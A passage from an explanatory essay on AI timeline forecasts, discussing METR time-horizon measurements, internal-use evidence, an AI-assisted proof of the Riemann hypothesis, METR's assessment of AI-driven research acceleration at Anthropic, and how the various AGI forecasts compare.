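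Other forecasters think AI systems will solve the problem themselves or won't need to. If models can do AI research, they can run thousands of experiments at once to look for a more efficient learning algorithm. They can also automate most work without one, for the economic reasons given in the previous section. Forecasters who take this view include Dario Amodei, who guesses that the gap doesn't matter, and the AI Futures Project, which publishes detailed scenarios of AI progress.

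### Tasks that take a day

The nonprofit METR gives AI models tasks, mostly in software, that skilled people have also done or whose length experts have estimated. A model's time horizon is the length, in human working time, of the tasks it completes half the time. The effective horizon in Cotra's formula is instead the length of a training example. Alexander treats the two as the same when he argues that METR's results rule out her shortest horizon. But models learn mostly by predicting the next token and can now do tasks that take people hours, so the results are arguably evidence that short examples are enough and that training would take less compute.

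Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons (the length of human work that models can finish about half the time) are doubling about every 3.6 months. They also report that public models reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. If the doubling continues, the horizon will reach a month of human work (167 hours) by September 2027 and a year's work by the autumn of 2028.

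Measuring such long tasks is difficult. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a January update, only 5 of the 31 tasks estimated at eight hours or more had a measured human completion time. Cotra (2026), who worked at METR by then, explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the older tests gave little information about the best models. In January she had predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. Weeks later, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66, and she decided she had been much too cautious. The 27 hours measured in November is close to her original prediction, but the new tasks are harder, so it doesn't show that she was right the first time.

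The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but one kind of error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3, equivalent to a little over four months of growth at the current rate.

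However, a doubling isn't equally hard everywhere on the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI, so a model that can do one can usually do the others. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid growth while models were passing through that range came from the scale's uneven difficulty. Beyond 30 minutes, Fithian found that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, which makes recent doublings easier to compare with each other.

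Time horizons have also grown without larger training runs. METR measured Grok 4's at 109 minutes, on a slightly older version of the tests. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours, and Anthropic says most of its 2026 models took less than 1e26 FLOP, under a fifth of Grok 4's total. A forecast based only on the FLOP of the final training run would have missed most of that improvement.

### Results from inside the companies

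Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks these benchmarks give a misleading picture of real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. By his figures, models reach 80% reliability only on tasks that would take a person up to about 12 minutes at OpenAI or 9 minutes at Google. The same models' benchmark scores would predict limits 33 times as long at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google.

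Naam's comparison uses time horizons that METR did not measure, converted from Epoch AI's general capability index, though a conversion error would have to be very large to explain a factor of 33. The standard is also stricter than METR's headline figure, since a model that finishes a 27-hour task half the time may manage only much shorter ones four times out of five. Most work lacks the clear goal and automatic score of a benchmark task. Real tasks can also be vague or impossible, an objection Naam himself lists.

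METR found a similar divide when it added more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Similarly, when Epoch AI tested models on its own work, even the best fell short of its standard for employees.

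### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, first stated in 1859, concerns how the prime numbers are distributed and was the most famous open problem in mathematics. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, describes the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The next day, independent mathematicians ran several separate checking programs on the proof and confirmed that every step was valid.

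Few people expected this so soon. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, the same decade as Cotra's original median for transformative AI. Expert forecasters had given a 10% chance that by the end of 2026 anyone would solve another of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions that includes this one.

The proof was joint work. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge steered the search from a simpler mathematical setting toward one where two ideas might work together, and that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

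The proof weakens Bouchard's conclusion. Models still need far more text and practice than any mathematician, but one of them helped solve a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for 167 years. A learner with poor sample efficiency can therefore reach at least human level at some tasks.

Mathematics is also where poor sample efficiency matters least. A computer can generate endless problems and check each attempted proof, so a model can practice millions of times using only computation, much as AlphaStar did with StarCraft. Nobody can set up the same kind of practice for judging which research project is worth a year. Williams raises the possibility that this kind of ability doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, and that models could solve the hardest problems there while struggling to plan a wedding.

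This is why Sutskever's diagnosis holds up better than Bouchard's. Weak generalization would produce this unevenness, with superb results where developers can supply unlimited practice and ordinary ones elsewhere. The near-perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games are evidence against Sutskever's diagnosis, but only for short games with fixed rules.

The progress of language models doesn't affect Byrnes's main claim, because it can't show that a better algorithm doesn't exist. It does weaken his expectation that such an algorithm is necessary. Language models can do considerably more without it than his argument would suggest, and each advance reduces the range of work that only a new algorithm could do.

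### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Forecasters who expect AGI soonest rely most on evidence from inside Anthropic. METR examined the company's research in October 2026, with access to internal data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz 2026) reports METR's conclusion that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). "RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. METR guessed that AI was responsible for around 80% of the acceleration. Measured on a log scale, that share would account for a speedup of about 1.7 times (2^0.8).

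Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* by bringing their forecasts forward. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold acceleration by November. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow things down. They count this milestone as reached when a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones, even if the humans were the best in the world. They also put the chance that AI can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Their simple extrapolations give dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

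METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. According to the report, much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. The estimate covers one company over a period of months, and a short burst of progress can look like a new trend.

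In a separate evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's strongest models, METR (2026) thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that the model could fully automate AI research, although METR had found a substantial improvement over Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. Much of AI research consists of such tasks, since a training run produces a loss and a benchmark gives a score, but someone also has to choose which experiments to run. The models' useless evaluation designs are evidence that they are weak at making those choices.

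How much these weaknesses delay AGI depends on whether AI's judgment improves along with its other skills. Lifland and colleagues base their simplest projection on research taste, the ability to pick good experiments, and they expect it to keep improving at the recent rate. But METR has only just begun to test such skills with open-ended tasks, so there is no long public record of how quickly they improve. In August, before METR's report, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they didn't know which time horizon would mean that AI had automated coding, or whether any finite one would.

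The forecasts also concern different events, which explains some of the distance between their dates.

| Forecast | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | transformative model becomes affordable | 2052 |
| Cotra, 2022 | transformative AI | 2040 |
| Davidson, 2023 | AGI | 2043 |
| Davidson's model with Epoch AI's inputs, 2025 | AGI | 2030 |
| Sutskever, 2025 | system that learns as well as a person | 2030 to 2045 |
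| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

A superhuman AI researcher could exist years before a system that learns as well as a person, if models become excellent at running experiments but still need thousands of examples to learn anything else. Lifland and colleagues expect the gap to be short because they think such researchers would quickly fix whatever was missing. Their forecast would fail if finding a better learning algorithm mostly required the kind of judgment that METR's staff found lacking, because faster coding and more experiments would then help much less than one would expect from the time horizons.
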